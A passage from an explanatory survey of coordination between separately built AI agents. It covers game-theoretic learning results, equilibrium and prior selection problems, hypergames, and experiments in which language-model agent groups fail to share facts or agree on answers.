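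That last clause can lead to behaviour outside any Nash equilibrium. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets −5. Each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so in a single round the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. Suppose, though, an agent thinks that whichever choice it makes, the other will make the same one with probability s. It expects 3s − 5(1 − s) from cooperating and 5(1 − s) from defecting, so it cooperates if s is at least 10/13, or about 0.77. Two copies of one program would easily meet this threshold. Philosophers call this reasoning evidential decision theory, because the agent treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. Under causal decision theory, the agent considers only what its choice causes, so it defects.

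Meulemans and colleagues argue that agents should expect such similarities, because they often share a base model or have arrived at similar solutions to similar tasks. A prior that favours simple universes also supports this expectation, since one short program can describe two similar agents. The value of s is much less obvious for agents from different developers. Mistakes about s may also last, because if both agents always cooperate, neither learns whether the other would have defected along with it. The guarantees also apply to idealised agents, which use a prior over all computable universes that no real system could calculate.

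A grain of truth is much easier to obtain when agents change partners often. Suppose a dispatcher pairs agents at random from two large populations each morning, and after each round newcomers with no history replace one agent in a hundred. If the mix of behaviour in each population is steady, an agent's partner each day is an independent draw from the same mix. The assumption that each action has a fixed unknown probability, which failed in matching pennies, is now correct. Agents that live long enough learn the true frequencies and respond well to them, so average play comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the one-day game. This argument doesn't guarantee that the populations will reach a steady mix. Also, an agent that never meets the same partner twice can't teach it to go north or punish it for going south.

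### Agents that sample one hypothesis at a time

Kalai and Lehrer's players weigh all their hypotheses and choose the action with the highest expected payoff. Tests by Sobotka and colleagues showed that language models don't reliably do this. Kang's *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that draw one hypothesis about their partner at random, according to their current probabilities, and play a best response to it. Kang calls this method posterior-sampling best response. It is Thompson sampling applied to the partner's strategy.

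Sampling costs the agent little once it is fairly sure. If the agent gives probability pₖ to each strategy k on a finite menu, its expected loss compared with weighing them all is at most

1 − Σ pₖ²,

with payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1. The expression is the chance that two independent draws from the agent's beliefs would differ. For the dispatch agent that has seen ten trips north, it is 0.16. On the eleventh morning that agent would go north with probability 0.91, where an exact optimiser would go for certain. After twenty trips the bound is about 0.0002.

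Kang's theorem applies to agents that see all actions, know their own payoffs and play a game outside the MM* class. It assumes that each agent's menu contains the partner's true strategy, and that evidence eventually rules out every strategy on the menu that would call for a different response. Under these conditions, with probability one, play eventually gets and stays as close as one likes to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the repeated game. An extension covers agents that must learn their own payoffs from noisy private rewards, provided the true payoffs are also on a menu and the evidence is again good enough.

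The assumption about the menu is demanding. Kang argues that even a partner that changes as it learns has one fixed, if complicated, strategy, made up of its starting beliefs and its rule for updating them. That is correct, but the menu must then contain that strategy, or one that matches it for practical purposes, and not just simple labels such as "always cooperate". Nachbar raised much the same difficulty. For the short menus in the experiments, Kang argues that wrong labels fail as soon as they predict an action that doesn't happen.

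Kang also proves a weaker result for agents that predict only their partner's next action and respond to it. If they all respond deterministically and learn to predict each other's actions, play eventually reaches a Nash equilibrium of the single-round game. These agents have no reason to give up an immediate gain to avoid later retaliation, so the result doesn't extend to equilibria that depend on the threat of retaliation.

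### Five repeated games with Qwen 3.5-27B

Kang tested these predictions by pairing two fresh copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open-weight model, in each run. The copies chose at the same time, saw the full history of actions and couldn't send messages. Each run lasted at least 200 rounds, with a 0.75 probability of continuing after each round from then on. Kang did 20 runs for each combination of game and decision rule and scored rounds 190 to 200.

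The decision rules were:

- direct choice, with the model's usual reasoning switched off;
- predict-then-act, in which the model first predicted the partner's next action and then chose its own;
- posterior sampling, in which the model picked a label for the partner's strategy from a menu, and simulated play then found the best reply to it.

One of the five games was the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given above. In Battle of the Sexes, two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. In the promotion game, two firms do best by taking turns offering discounts, under the threat of a price war. In the Samaritan game, a helper wants the recipient to work. In the lemons game, a seller chooses a product's quality before the buyer can judge it.

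Kang measured success in two ways. The looser measure counted a round as successful if the two actions fitted either a single-round Nash equilibrium or a cooperative equilibrium of the repeated game. The stricter one counted only the actions that a particular cooperative equilibrium prescribed for that round. Each cell below gives the percentage of successful rounds for direct choice, predict-then-act and posterior sampling, in that order.

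| Game | Any equilibrium, known payoffs | Cooperative target, known payoffs | Any equilibrium, unknown payoffs | Cooperative target, unknown payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 78.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 99.5 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 15.0 / 72.7 |
| Promotion | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 100 / 70.9 / 100 | 0 / 3.6 / 75.9 |
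| Samaritan | 100 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 99.5 | 69.1 / 60.0 / 90.5 | 5.0 / 4.5 / 79.1 |
| Lemons | 0 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 94.5 / 100 / 100 | 10.0 / 5.0 / 75.0 |

The model usually succeeded on the looser measure even without explicit reasoning, but that measure is easy to satisfy. In the prisoner's dilemma, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection count as success, so a pair that alternated between them would still score 100 per cent.

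The rules differ clearly on the stricter measure, as Kang's theory predicts. Agents that looked only one move ahead almost never followed the cooperative pattern. Agents that considered whole strategies nearly always followed it when they knew the payoffs, and followed it in roughly three-quarters of rounds when they had to learn them. In the Samaritan game, the recipient gets −1 a round under this pattern, compared with 0 in the single-round equilibrium. It has a reason to follow the pattern only if it takes account of the punishment for shirking, which would leave it with −2.

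These agents had outside help, though. In the tests on the stricter measure, the prompt described the cooperative equilibrium and told each agent to expect its partner to follow it. Recommending an equilibrium is the second of a referee's jobs, so the experiment shows that agents can carry out a suggested equilibrium, but not that they can find one unaided. Kang describes it as a test of implementation given favourable beliefs. Posterior sampling also relied partly on simulated play, so the added search may explain as much of the gap between the rules as the model's reasoning does.

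The predict-then-act rule comes from Akata and colleagues' *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), which is best read as a historical baseline because the models it tested are now several generations old. Kang groups it with other experiments in which cooperation emerged but was fragile, changing with the opponent and with small details of the prompt. Kang's results are consistent with those findings in one respect, since the rule scored 100 per cent on the looser measure in every game with known payoffs and 0 on the stricter one.

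Every test also used symmetric self-play. Both agents had the same weights, the same kind of prompt and the same menu of strategies, so each started with a good idea of how its partner would think. Separately built agents lack much of this common background. To test whether agents with different world models converge, researchers would have to pair models from different developers, or give two agents different menus so that one agent's real strategy is missing from the other's menu.

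### Accurate forecasts and different facts

When all of Kalai and Lehrer's conditions hold, the players' forecasts of one another's play merge, but their beliefs about the world may not. The two agents that always go south for different reasons forecast each other's road perfectly and still disagree about the bridge.

The condition that players know their own payoffs normally rules out this case. An agent that is wrong about the bridge is wrong about what it would get from north–north, so it doesn't know its own payoffs. Without that condition, accurate forecasts guarantee only a self-confirming equilibrium, which may not be a Nash equilibrium, as in the supplier example.

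Kang's extension to unknown payoffs does not solve this, because it assumes that an agent's evidence eventually rules out every payoff table that would change how it values its options. A truck that never crosses the bridge gets no such evidence. In the experiment, the candidate tables were variations on the true one, with nine possible values for each payoff. The prompt also directed both agents towards the cooperative actions whose payoffs they needed to learn.

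In the e-mail game, by contrast, both agents usually know that the bridge is open, but they stay south because neither can be sure enough of what the other will do. So a developer who wants to know whether two agents agree has to check separately whether they predict each other correctly and whether they believe the same facts. The developer can check the first from their record, and could check the second by asking each agent what it would earn if both trucks went north tomorrow. Two agents that have always predicted each other correctly might answer 4 and −6.

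## Separately built agents with different priors or different models of the game

Kang's paired agents ran on the same model and were prompted to play a specific equilibrium. Agents from two companies don't start with a shared model or prompt. But each company chooses how its agent will learn and reason, and those choices are also moves in a game.

*Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) describes a learning game in which developers deploy their agents at the same time. Each developer chooses a learning algorithm, a rule that determines its agent's next action from everything the agent has observed. Each developer's payoff is what it gets in the long run when the agents interact. In a learning equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium of this game, no developer would gain by deploying a different agent. To isolate coordination failures, Clifton assumes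 that each agent pursues exactly what its developer wants.

Developers with different aims could agree on a welfare function, which scores outcomes by how good they are for everyone (for example, by adding up the payoffs). Each could then build an agent that tries to maximize this score and punishes any agent that doesn't. According to Clifton, the agents may still follow different equilibria (the equilibrium selection problem) or start with different priors (the prior selection problem).

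### Two fair agents in a game of Chicken

Clifton's example of the first problem is a repeated game of Chicken, in which two players meet head-on and each either gives way or goes ahead. If only the first goes ahead, the first gets 5 and the second gets −1. If only the second goes ahead, the first gets −1.5 and the second gets 2. If both go ahead, they crash, which is worse for each than giving way.

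When players care enough about the future, threats of punishment can support many patterns of play as equilibria of the repeated game. At least two of them look fair. The agents could take turns, which gives the first an average payoff of 1.75 and the second 0.5. Or they could equalise their payoffs by letting the second agent go ahead twelve times for every seven times the first does, which gives each an average of 17/19, or about 0.89.

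Suppose one developer trains its agents to take turns and another trains its agents to equalise payoffs. Agents from the same developer do well together. But when a turn-taker in the first role meets an equaliser in the second, the turn-taker goes ahead in eight of the first sixteen rounds and the equaliser gives way in at most seven, so they crash at least once. Each then treats the other as having broken the agreement and punishes it, which in this game means going ahead regardless, so they keep crashing for as long as the punishments last.

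The two developers' choices create an equilibrium mismatch, although each developer could defend its own choice as fair. Neither would have found the problem by testing its agent against copies of itself. Clifton concludes that we can't judge an agent's safety without knowing which other agents it will meet.

Baliga and Sjöström (2009) show in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* that if the players in Chicken are suitably uncertain about each other's payoffs, the game can have a single equilibrium, so they don't have to choose between several. But their solution concept, Bayesian Nash equilibrium, ordinarily requires a common prior over those payoffs, so developers who relied on this result would first have to solve the prior selection problem.

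### Disagreement about what is fair

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, tested how learning agents cope when there is more than one fair outcome. They use "normative disagreement" for cases in which developers train their agents separately on incompatible welfare functions. Their simplest game is a lopsided version of Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to go to the same concert:

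| | Second player chooses Bach | Second player chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First player chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A utilitarian welfare function adds the two players' payoffs, so Bach scores higher than Stravinsky, 5 to 4. An egalitarian one counts only the worse-off player's payoff, so Stravinsky scores higher, 2 to 1. The Nash welfare function multiplies the payoffs, which gives each concert a score of 4. Choosing between the concerts with a coin toss that both players can see scores higher, because the expected payoffs are 3 and 1.5, and 3 × 1.5 = 4.5.

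The disagreement disappears if the game is symmetric. With payoffs of (3, 2) for Bach and (2, 3) for Stravinsky, the coin toss gives each player 2.5 on average, and every welfare function that treats the players alike selects it if it is available.

Stastny and colleagues used two learning methods. The first, a version of tit-for-tat, trains an agent to cooperate according to a given welfare function and to punish a partner that defects. The second, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), has no explicit welfare function, and each agent accounts for how its own changes will affect what the other learns. The researchers compared play between agents trained together (self-play) with play between agents from separate training runs (cross-play).

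In the prisoner's dilemma and a simple coin-collecting game, which each have one obvious way to cooperate, agents typically cooperated in cross-play too. In the concert game and a lopsided coin game, agents did slightly worse in cross-play than in self-play when they had the same welfare function, and much worse when they had different ones.

*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a March 2021 working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, gives average payoffs over 40 training runs of the repeated concert game. "Inequity-averse" here describes a welfare function that adds the payoffs and subtracts a penalty for inequality.

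| Tit-for-tat agents | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play, both utilitarian | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Self-play, both inequity-averse | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Cross-play, both utilitarian | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Cross-play, both inequity-averse | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Cross-play, one of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The zeros are to be expected, because the two agents are fixed on different equilibria and can't respond to a mismatch. Each goes to its own concert every time, and neither counts the other's choice as defection, so neither reacts.

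The results for LOLA are more worrying, because nobody gave those agents different ideas of fairness. Their average payoffs fell from 2.69 and 1.34 in self-play to 1.30 and 0.70 in cross-play. Different runs of the same method had settled on different outcomes: always Bach, always Stravinsky, or alternating between them. Two developers could therefore end up with mismatched agents even if they ran the same training code.

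In the lopsided coin game, a tit-for-tat agent sometimes classified its partner's behaviour as defection and punished it, although the partner was following an impartial welfare function. LOLA provides weaker evidence in this game because nearly all of its agents learned roughly egalitarian behaviour, which left little disagreement to measure.

These were small networks in simple games, and the researchers discarded some training runs, including those in which utilitarian training had produced the egalitarian outcome. People face a similar conflict between equality and efficiency in games with unequal payoffs. Romero and Zhang (2018) studied this conflict in *Normative conflict and history dependence in repeated coordination games* by gradually changing how unequal the payoffs were.

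### Why flexible agents can lose out

Stastny and colleagues then gave the tit-for-tat agent a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. When it detects that its partner is following a different welfare function, it draws again from its set, and it punishes only if it finds real defection. In the concert game, coordination failed only between agents whose sets shared no welfare function.

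But a flexible agent can be exploited. The working draft considers a simple protocol in which agents announce their sets and then follow a welfare function drawn at random from the overlap. If the sets don't overlap, each agent falls back on a default, which yields 1.0 and 0.3. With the ideal payoffs for each welfare function, the developers face this choice:

| | Second agent accepts only the inequity-averse function | Second agent accepts both |
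|---|---|---|
| First agent accepts only the utilitarian function | 1.0, 0.3 | 4, 1 |
| First agent accepts both | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

The developers' choice of how flexible to make their agents is another game of Chicken. If both agents are flexible, either developer gains by making its own agent stubborn, but if both do so, they get the worst outcome in the table.

Stastny and colleagues argue that this conflict isn't limited to their protocol. Suppose each agent plays its part in the equilibrium that its developer prefers. The first agent can't average more than 2 against the second. If it could, the first player in the Stravinsky equilibrium would gain by switching to the first agent's behaviour, which can't happen in an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, the second agent can't average more than 1. An agent that gave a stubborn partner more than these amounts would give the other developer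 a reason to be stubborn.

The limit of (2, 1) is still far better than the (0, 0) the agents got. They could reach it by attending Bach together in a third of the rounds, Stravinsky together in another third, and missing each other in the rest. The missed rounds are wasteful, but they keep either side from doing better by holding out than by accepting the other's equilibrium.

### Why capable bargainers might still fail

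More capable agents may still face these problems, even if they can read each other's programs and make binding commitments that depend on what they read, because an agent may have a reason not to read another's program.

Suppose two agents must divide 10 units. Each submits a program that demands a share, and if the demands add up to more than 10, both get nothing. The second agent may read the first's program before choosing its own. If it does, it will probably accept whatever that program leaves. The first agent's developer therefore has an incentive to write a program that demands 7 from an agent that has read it and perhaps only 5 from one that hasn't.

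If the second agent expects this, it expects to get 3 from reading. Suppose it also thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the first program demands 5 from agents that haven't read it. Then it expects to get 3.5 from committing to demand 5 without reading, so it prefers not to read, even though it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that both will get nothing.

The second agent could instead commit without reading the first agent's program, but include a rule that lowers its demand if the two demands clash. This has the same problem, because the first agent's program can demand more from any program with such a rule.

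The agents might also coordinate by reasoning alike, as in the earlier example of two similar agents in a prisoner's dilemma. But even if both use the same decision theory, they may model the bargain differently, notice different evidence or use different shortcuts. Some groups of agents may be able to predict their own members well but not members of other groups.

A long record of past behaviour might not be enough either. Kalai and Lehrer's players learn about the same repeated game they go on playing, but a record of small commercial deals may be a poor guide to a single bargain with much higher stakes, especially if the other agent has changed its beliefs since then.

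Failure is not inevitable. The second agent would read the program if it thought the chance of a matching demand was below 0.6. A developer can also write a program that concedes only if the other program would have made the same demand of a program that offered no concession. An agent that raised its demand to exploit the concession would then not receive it.

### A threat that goes wrong because of a prior

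Stastny and colleagues' agents disagreed about fairness but had the same correct model of their environment, including each other's rewards. Clifton uses a threat to illustrate his second problem, which arises when agents also have different beliefs.

Suppose one agent threatens to damage another unless the target hands over resources. A committed threatener will carry out the threat if the target refuses and a bluffer won't, but both can send the same message. The target loses 4 if it gives in, 10 if the threat is carried out, and nothing if it refuses a bluffer. If the target assigns probability p to the threatener being committed, its expected loss from refusing is 10p, so it gives in only if p is at least 0.4.

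Suppose a committed threatener gains 4 if the target gives in and loses 5 if it has to carry out the threat. It therefore makes the threat only if it expects the target to give in, which depends on what it thinks the target's credence is. The following results are for a threatener that really is committed:

| Target's credence | Threatener's estimate of it | Result | Target gets | Threatener gets |
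|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | Threat made, refused and carried out | −10 | −5 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | No threat | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | Threat made, target gives in | −4 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | No threat | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, both agents choose sensibly given their beliefs, and both get their worst outcome. A shared credence of either 0.2 or 0.6 prevents this, but the target is much better off with 0.2. Developers could therefore agree that their agents need a common prior and still argue over which one. In the last row, the threatener's mistake protects the target.

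These results assume that hearing the threat doesn't change the target's credence. Whether it should depends on how often each kind of threatener makes threats. By Bayes' rule, if committed threateners threaten at rate c and bluffers at rate b, the target's credence after hearing the threat is

0.2c / (0.2c + 0.8b).

If committed threateners and bluffers threaten at the same rate, the target's credence that a threatener is committed stays at 0.2. For it to reach 0.4, committed threateners must threaten at least 8/3 times as often as bluffers. That is unlikely if a bluffer loses nothing when the target refuses, while a committed threatener loses 5. Bluffers should then threaten at least as often as committed threateners, so hearing a threat should leave the target's credence unchanged or lower it.

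The outcome can be different if a bluffer loses reputation when its bluff fails. Suppose that loss is worth 6 and the agents share the prior of 0.2. There is then an equilibrium in which every committed threatener threatens, 37.5 per cent of bluffers do, and the target gives in 60 per cent of the time. The target's credence after a threat is exactly 0.4, so it is indifferent between giving in and resisting, and bluffers break even. A committed threatener expects to gain 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4 by threatening, so it goes ahead. Committed threateners then have to carry out their threats in 8 per cent of all encounters, even though the agents have a common prior. Clifton's claim that a common prior always prevents executed threats therefore holds in his simpler model, where the target doesn't update on the threat, but not in general.

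Agents can't settle on a prior by averaging what they report, because the target of a threat has an incentive to understate its credence that the threatener will carry it out if refused. If both agents actually hold 0.6, the target can report 0 and lower the average to 0.3, below the level at which it would give in. Clifton suggests that developers agree in advance on a measure of how well a credence fits the data both agents have seen. For example, if the measure is average squared error, and both agents have records of fifty comparable threats that targets refused, ten of which threateners carried out, the best-fitting credence is 0.2. The developers would still have to agree on which past threats are comparable.

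### Is the problem just not knowing one's partner?

A critic could say that equilibria and priors are a roundabout way of saying that an agent doesn't know who its partner is. If it knew how the partner would behave, it could choose a best response, and neither selection problem would arise. On this view, designers should prepare agents for a wide range of partners, including irrational ones, rather than look for solutions that work only between ideal reasoners.

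The critic is right that an agent with an accurate model of its partner would avoid the crashes in Chicken. But two agents that are trying to model each other run into the nested-model problem from the previous section. They can describe their nested beliefs consistently if they agree on a list of possible situations, but they may still disagree about how likely each one is, which is the prior selection problem again.

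Clifton argues that developers can address this problem before deployment by coordinating on how their agents choose between equilibria and form beliefs. This would give the agents knowledge of their partners that they couldn't easily acquire later. If developers can't coordinate on everything, they could agree on procedures for the encounters with the highest stakes. The two views recommend different work, and both kinds may be needed, because agents whose developers have agreed on some matters will still meet agents whose developers haven't.

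### When agents think they are playing different games

Separately built agents may differ in which possibilities they consider as well as in their priors, because one may have no representation of an action or a player that matters to the other. Hypergames, mentioned in the first section, describe this case. Trencsenyi and colleagues trace the idea to a 1977 paper by Bennett. In a hypergame, each player i has a perceived game Gᵢ, which consists of the players, actions and preferences as i sees them.

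In 1988, Wang and colleagues organised hypergames into levels:

- At level 0, all players see the same game.
- At level 1, players see different games, and none of them suspects it.
- At level 2, at least one player knows that others may see a different game, and has its own view Gᵢⱼ of the game that each player j sees.
- At level 3, players also have views of how others see other players' games.

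The truck agents that don't know they disagree about the bridge are in a level-1 hypergame, as are Murooka and Yamamoto's producers when they don't know they disagree. The hypergame Nash equilibrium described in the first section is the level-1 version, which must be a Nash equilibrium in every Gᵢ. The level-2 version must be a Nash equilibrium in every Gᵢⱼ.

Trencsenyi and colleagues use rock-paper-scissors to illustrate how two players can perceive different games. The first player knows all three moves, but the second has never heard of scissors and thinks that both players can choose only rock or paper. With the usual payoffs of 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, paper scores higher than rock in the second player's game, whatever the first player does. The second player therefore always plays paper and expects the first to do the same.

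In the first player's game, the only Nash equilibrium is to play rock, paper and scissors one third of the time each. The second player's game doesn't include scissors, so that mix isn't possible there and no hypergame Nash equilibrium exists. If the first player is unaware of the difference and plays the equal mix, its average payoff against the second player's paper is 0. In a level 2 hypergame, where the first player knows the second is unaware of scissors, it plays scissors and wins every round.

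Hypergame theorists call this kind of unexpected result strategic surprise. The winning combination, scissors against paper, isn't a hypergame Nash equilibrium either, since the second player would not choose paper if it understood what was happening. A hypergame Nash equilibrium is play that looks stable from every player's point of view, which excludes play that is profitable because one player's view is wrong.

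In another approach, Vane's hypergame normal form, a player assigns probabilities to the ways its opponent may be thinking. In Trencsenyi and colleagues' example, the player assigns 0.5 to an opponent that mixes rock and paper equally, 0.25 to one that plays as people do in a large set of online games, and 0.25 to one that mixes all three moves equally. The player therefore expects rock 41 per cent of the time, paper 42 per cent and scissors 17 per cent. Its best reply is paper, with an expected payoff of about 0.25.

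Vane's method also allows for the possibility that this prediction is wrong. It scores a strategy s as

(1 − g) × (expected payoff under the player's beliefs) + g × (worst-case payoff),

where g is the player's "fear of being outguessed". The worst case for paper is −1, while mixing all three moves equally guarantees an average of 0. The player should therefore choose paper if g is below about 0.2 and mix equally if it is higher. Against the opponent in the previous example, which always plays paper, either choice averages only 0. The player suspected that its opponent didn't know about scissors, but it was wrong about what such an opponent would do.

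Hypergame theory describes how agents' perceptions differ more fully than it explains how agents correct them. If a player's model of the game rules out scissors and its opponent plays scissors, Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the player should believe next. Gharesifard and Cortés have studied rules by which players update their misperceptions from the actions they observe, but there is no standard method.

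Trencsenyi and colleagues reviewed 380 search results and found 49 studies of hypergame models that an agent could itself use to reason or act. Of these, 33 modelled repeated interactions, which are closer to what deployed agents face than the one-off historical conflicts that early hypergame researchers analysed. But nearly half of the 49 were purely theoretical, 12 were experiments in controlled settings, and 15 were more practical applications. Nine of those 15 used simplified versions of the theory, and only three of the 49 studies explicitly specified the agent's architecture.

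Cybersecurity was the largest field, with many studies of how a defender can mislead an attacker, for example with decoys. Such a defender usually knows that the two sides see different games and benefits from it. But when two companies' agents misunderstand each other by accident, neither company may know there is a difference to correct. The review found no general-purpose language in which agents could describe their perceived games to one another. It found only a handful of studies that used language models, including one on how the models reason about each other in guessing games.

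## Experiments in which language-model agents must agree through messages

Two agents that see different games could tell each other what they see, and researchers have tested how well groups of language-model agents do this. Talking helps only if someone shares the relevant fact, the others combine it with what they already know, and all of them commit to the same answer. A failure at any of these three stages lowers the group's score, so the score alone doesn't show which stage failed.

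### Facts that nobody mentions

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark that uses the "hidden profile", a design psychologists have used with groups of people since 1985. Each group member receives the same shared facts and at least one fact that nobody else has. The shared facts favour a wrong answer, and only the private facts taken together show which answer is right. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

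In one task, four agents must decide whether to evacuate a village to West City, East Town or North Hill. All four know these facts:

- A bridge leads to West City, where the hotels have supplies.
- A tunnel leads to East Town, which offers shelter and volunteers.
- A driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill. The school there can take people but lacks privacy, and a mudslide has blocked the trails.

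Each agent also has one private fact:

- The first knows that the river is just below the bridge.
- The second knows that a dam upstream is about to release water.
- The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- The fourth knows that a massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

On the shared facts alone, North Hill looks like the worst choice, and no single private fact changes that. A water level below the bridge is harmless, and a release of water matters only if the river is already high. But the first two private facts together mean that the bridge will flood, and the other two mean that fire has cut off the tunnel, so only the driveway to North Hill is left.

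Shared facts come up more often than private ones because more agents can mention them. Suppose each agent mentions any given fact it holds with probability 0.3 before the group settles. A shared fact, which any of four agents can mention, comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 0.76. A private fact comes up with probability 0.3, and all four private facts come up with probability 0.3⁴, which is less than one per cent, so the agents mostly hear what they already knew. If all four then favour East Town, each may count the other three as confirmation, although all four opinions rest on the same shared facts.

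Li and colleagues tested 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families, including the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models of 2025, on 65 tasks of this kind. Accuracy averaged 30.1 per cent when the facts were spread among the agents and 80.7 per cent when a single agent had them all. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with the facts spread out, at 67.1 per cent, but scored 98.1 per cent when one agent had them all. Discussion made no real difference to GPT-5 Nano's results. How well a model reasoned on its own did not reliably predict how well it did in a group.

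The single-agent comparison shows that the tasks themselves aren't too hard for most of the models. To find out whether groups fail at sharing facts or at combining them, Li and colleagues varied the discussion in three of the tasks, using only GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025:

| Discussion | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.3% |
| Agents know that their information differs | 36.7% |
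| Prompt tells agents to share all their information | 46.7% |
| One of the four agents has instructions to dissent | 49.2% |
| An extra agent summarises the discussion each round | 10.0% |
| Every agent discloses all its facts in the first round | 96.7% |

When every fact was in the open, the agents combined them almost perfectly. They did better than single GPT-4.1 agents that had all the facts but no discussion, which scored 73.3 per cent. The groups' problem was therefore in sharing the facts. A summary couldn't fix this, because it contains only what somebody has already said. Longer discussions didn't fix it either, since accuracy peaked at 15 rounds and fell to 13.3 per cent at 20.

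The experiment's protocol may explain part of the failure. Agents were prompted to keep each message to one or two sentences, which leaves little room for a fact that doesn't yet seem to matter. The conference version of *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* adds a protocol in which each agent brings up new facts and challenges the leading answer, and this closed much of the gap across model families. Human groups had the same difficulty, scoring 38.5 per cent on the three tasks after a 15-minute chat, compared with 60.4 per cent for people who had all the facts.

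Most of these GPT-4.1 groups agreed on the wrong answer. With very cooperative prompts, 24.2 per cent of agents chose correctly, and a correct majority formed in 23.3 per cent of groups. These figures are close because the members of a group usually chose the same answer. With very conflictual prompts, 25.8 per cent of agents chose correctly, but no group had a correct majority. The cooperative groups agreed without pooling what they knew, like the two agents in an earlier section that each saw one coin.

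Larger groups gained less from talking. Discussion raised accuracy by 34.8 percentage points in groups of three and by 0.6 points in groups of seven. But groups of different sizes worked on different tasks, and each size above four had only five tasks, so the trend is suggestive at best.

### Data that agents exchange but don't combine

In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) study groups whose members know that the others hold the missing information. They divided the data for 30 computing tasks equally among teams of 2 to 100 agents, and every agent had to submit the answer for the whole data set. The agents communicated through direct messages, broadcasts or shared files. In the easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number, one agent can collect a result from each of the others. In the hardest, such as sorting, any agent's answer may depend on any other agent's data.

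All the agents in a team ran on the same open-weight model from 2025. Across 1,620 experiments, the average success rate was 36.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1, 16.9 per cent for gpt-oss-120b and 8.2 per cent for Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. Teams often organised themselves sensibly. For example, when they had to find the largest number, they sent nearly all messages to one agent, which gathered the results.

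For gpt-oss-120b, the success rates of teams and of one agent with all the data were these:

| Task and team size | One agent with all the data | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest tasks, 2 agents | 96.7% | 82.0% |
| Easiest tasks, 50 agents | 33.3% | 18.0% |
| Hardest tasks, 2 agents | 80.0% | 41.0% |
| Hardest tasks, 50 agents | 26.7% | 0.0% |

The amount of data grew with the team, so the single agent got worse too. Only the gap within each row measures how much dividing the work hurt performance. On the hardest tasks, even two agents succeeded only about half as often as the single agent.

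Liu and colleagues conclude that agents often collect enough information but can't combine it. They base this partly on DeepSeek-V3.1, which earned 88 per cent partial credit on the easiest tasks but was exactly right only 62 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence, because those tasks give partial credit for answers close to the truth, and an agent adding up a hundred numbers can get close after receiving only 97 of them.

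Their more direct analysis of the logs complicates the conclusion. The most common failure, in 37.2 per cent of the runs they classified, was that an agent submitted its answer before hearing from enough of the others. One agent in a team of 100 contacted 28 others and answered 208 when the correct answer was 114. In 29.9 per cent, the agents submitted different answers. In 28.6 per cent, an agent received all the data but still computed the wrong answer, for example submitting 619 instead of 620. Some runs fit more than one category.

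Only the last of these is clearly a failure to combine information. An agent that stops too early has misjudged whether it has enough information. Agents that submit different answers may have received different data or made different mistakes with the same data. The published counts correspond to about 300 runs, roughly half of them successful, so the percentages may not hold for all 1,620 experiments.

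### Choosing a number when any number will do

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) describes an experiment in which there were no facts to disagree about. Each agent was given a starting number between 0 and 50, and the group was asked to settle on one of the starting numbers. No agent had any reason to prefer one number to another. In each round, every agent proposed a number with a short justification, saw everyone's proposals, and voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

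The agents lacked a rule for choosing among many equally good equilibria. If they started with 12, 30, 41 and 7, and all followed the rule "take the lowest number on the first list", they would agree on 7 after one exchange. But nobody recommended a rule, and each agent had to guess how the others would move. They didn't face the generals' problem of coordinated attack, because no message was lost.

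Berdoz and colleagues ran 600 games with two small models from 2025, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and no malicious agents. Only 41.6 per cent ended in valid agreement, meaning all agents held the same number and one of them had started with it. The larger model succeeded 67.4 per cent of the time and the smaller one 15.8 per cent. The rate of valid agreement fell from 46.6 per cent in groups of four to 33.3 per cent in groups of sixteen.

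Most failed games ran out of time. Computer scientists call this a loss of liveness, meaning that a process never finishes, as opposed to finishing with a wrong result. One possible cause is that agents keep adjusting to one another's last proposal and so keep failing to match, like the two trucks that swapped roads every morning. Another is the voting rule, since agents that already hold the same number still have to vote to stop.

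Suspicion also made agreement less likely. Qwen3-14B reached valid agreement in 75.4 per cent of games when its prompt didn't mention malicious agents, but in 59.1 per cent when the prompt warned that there might be some, although there were none. The warning changed only what each agent could expect of the others.

### Agents that may do anything

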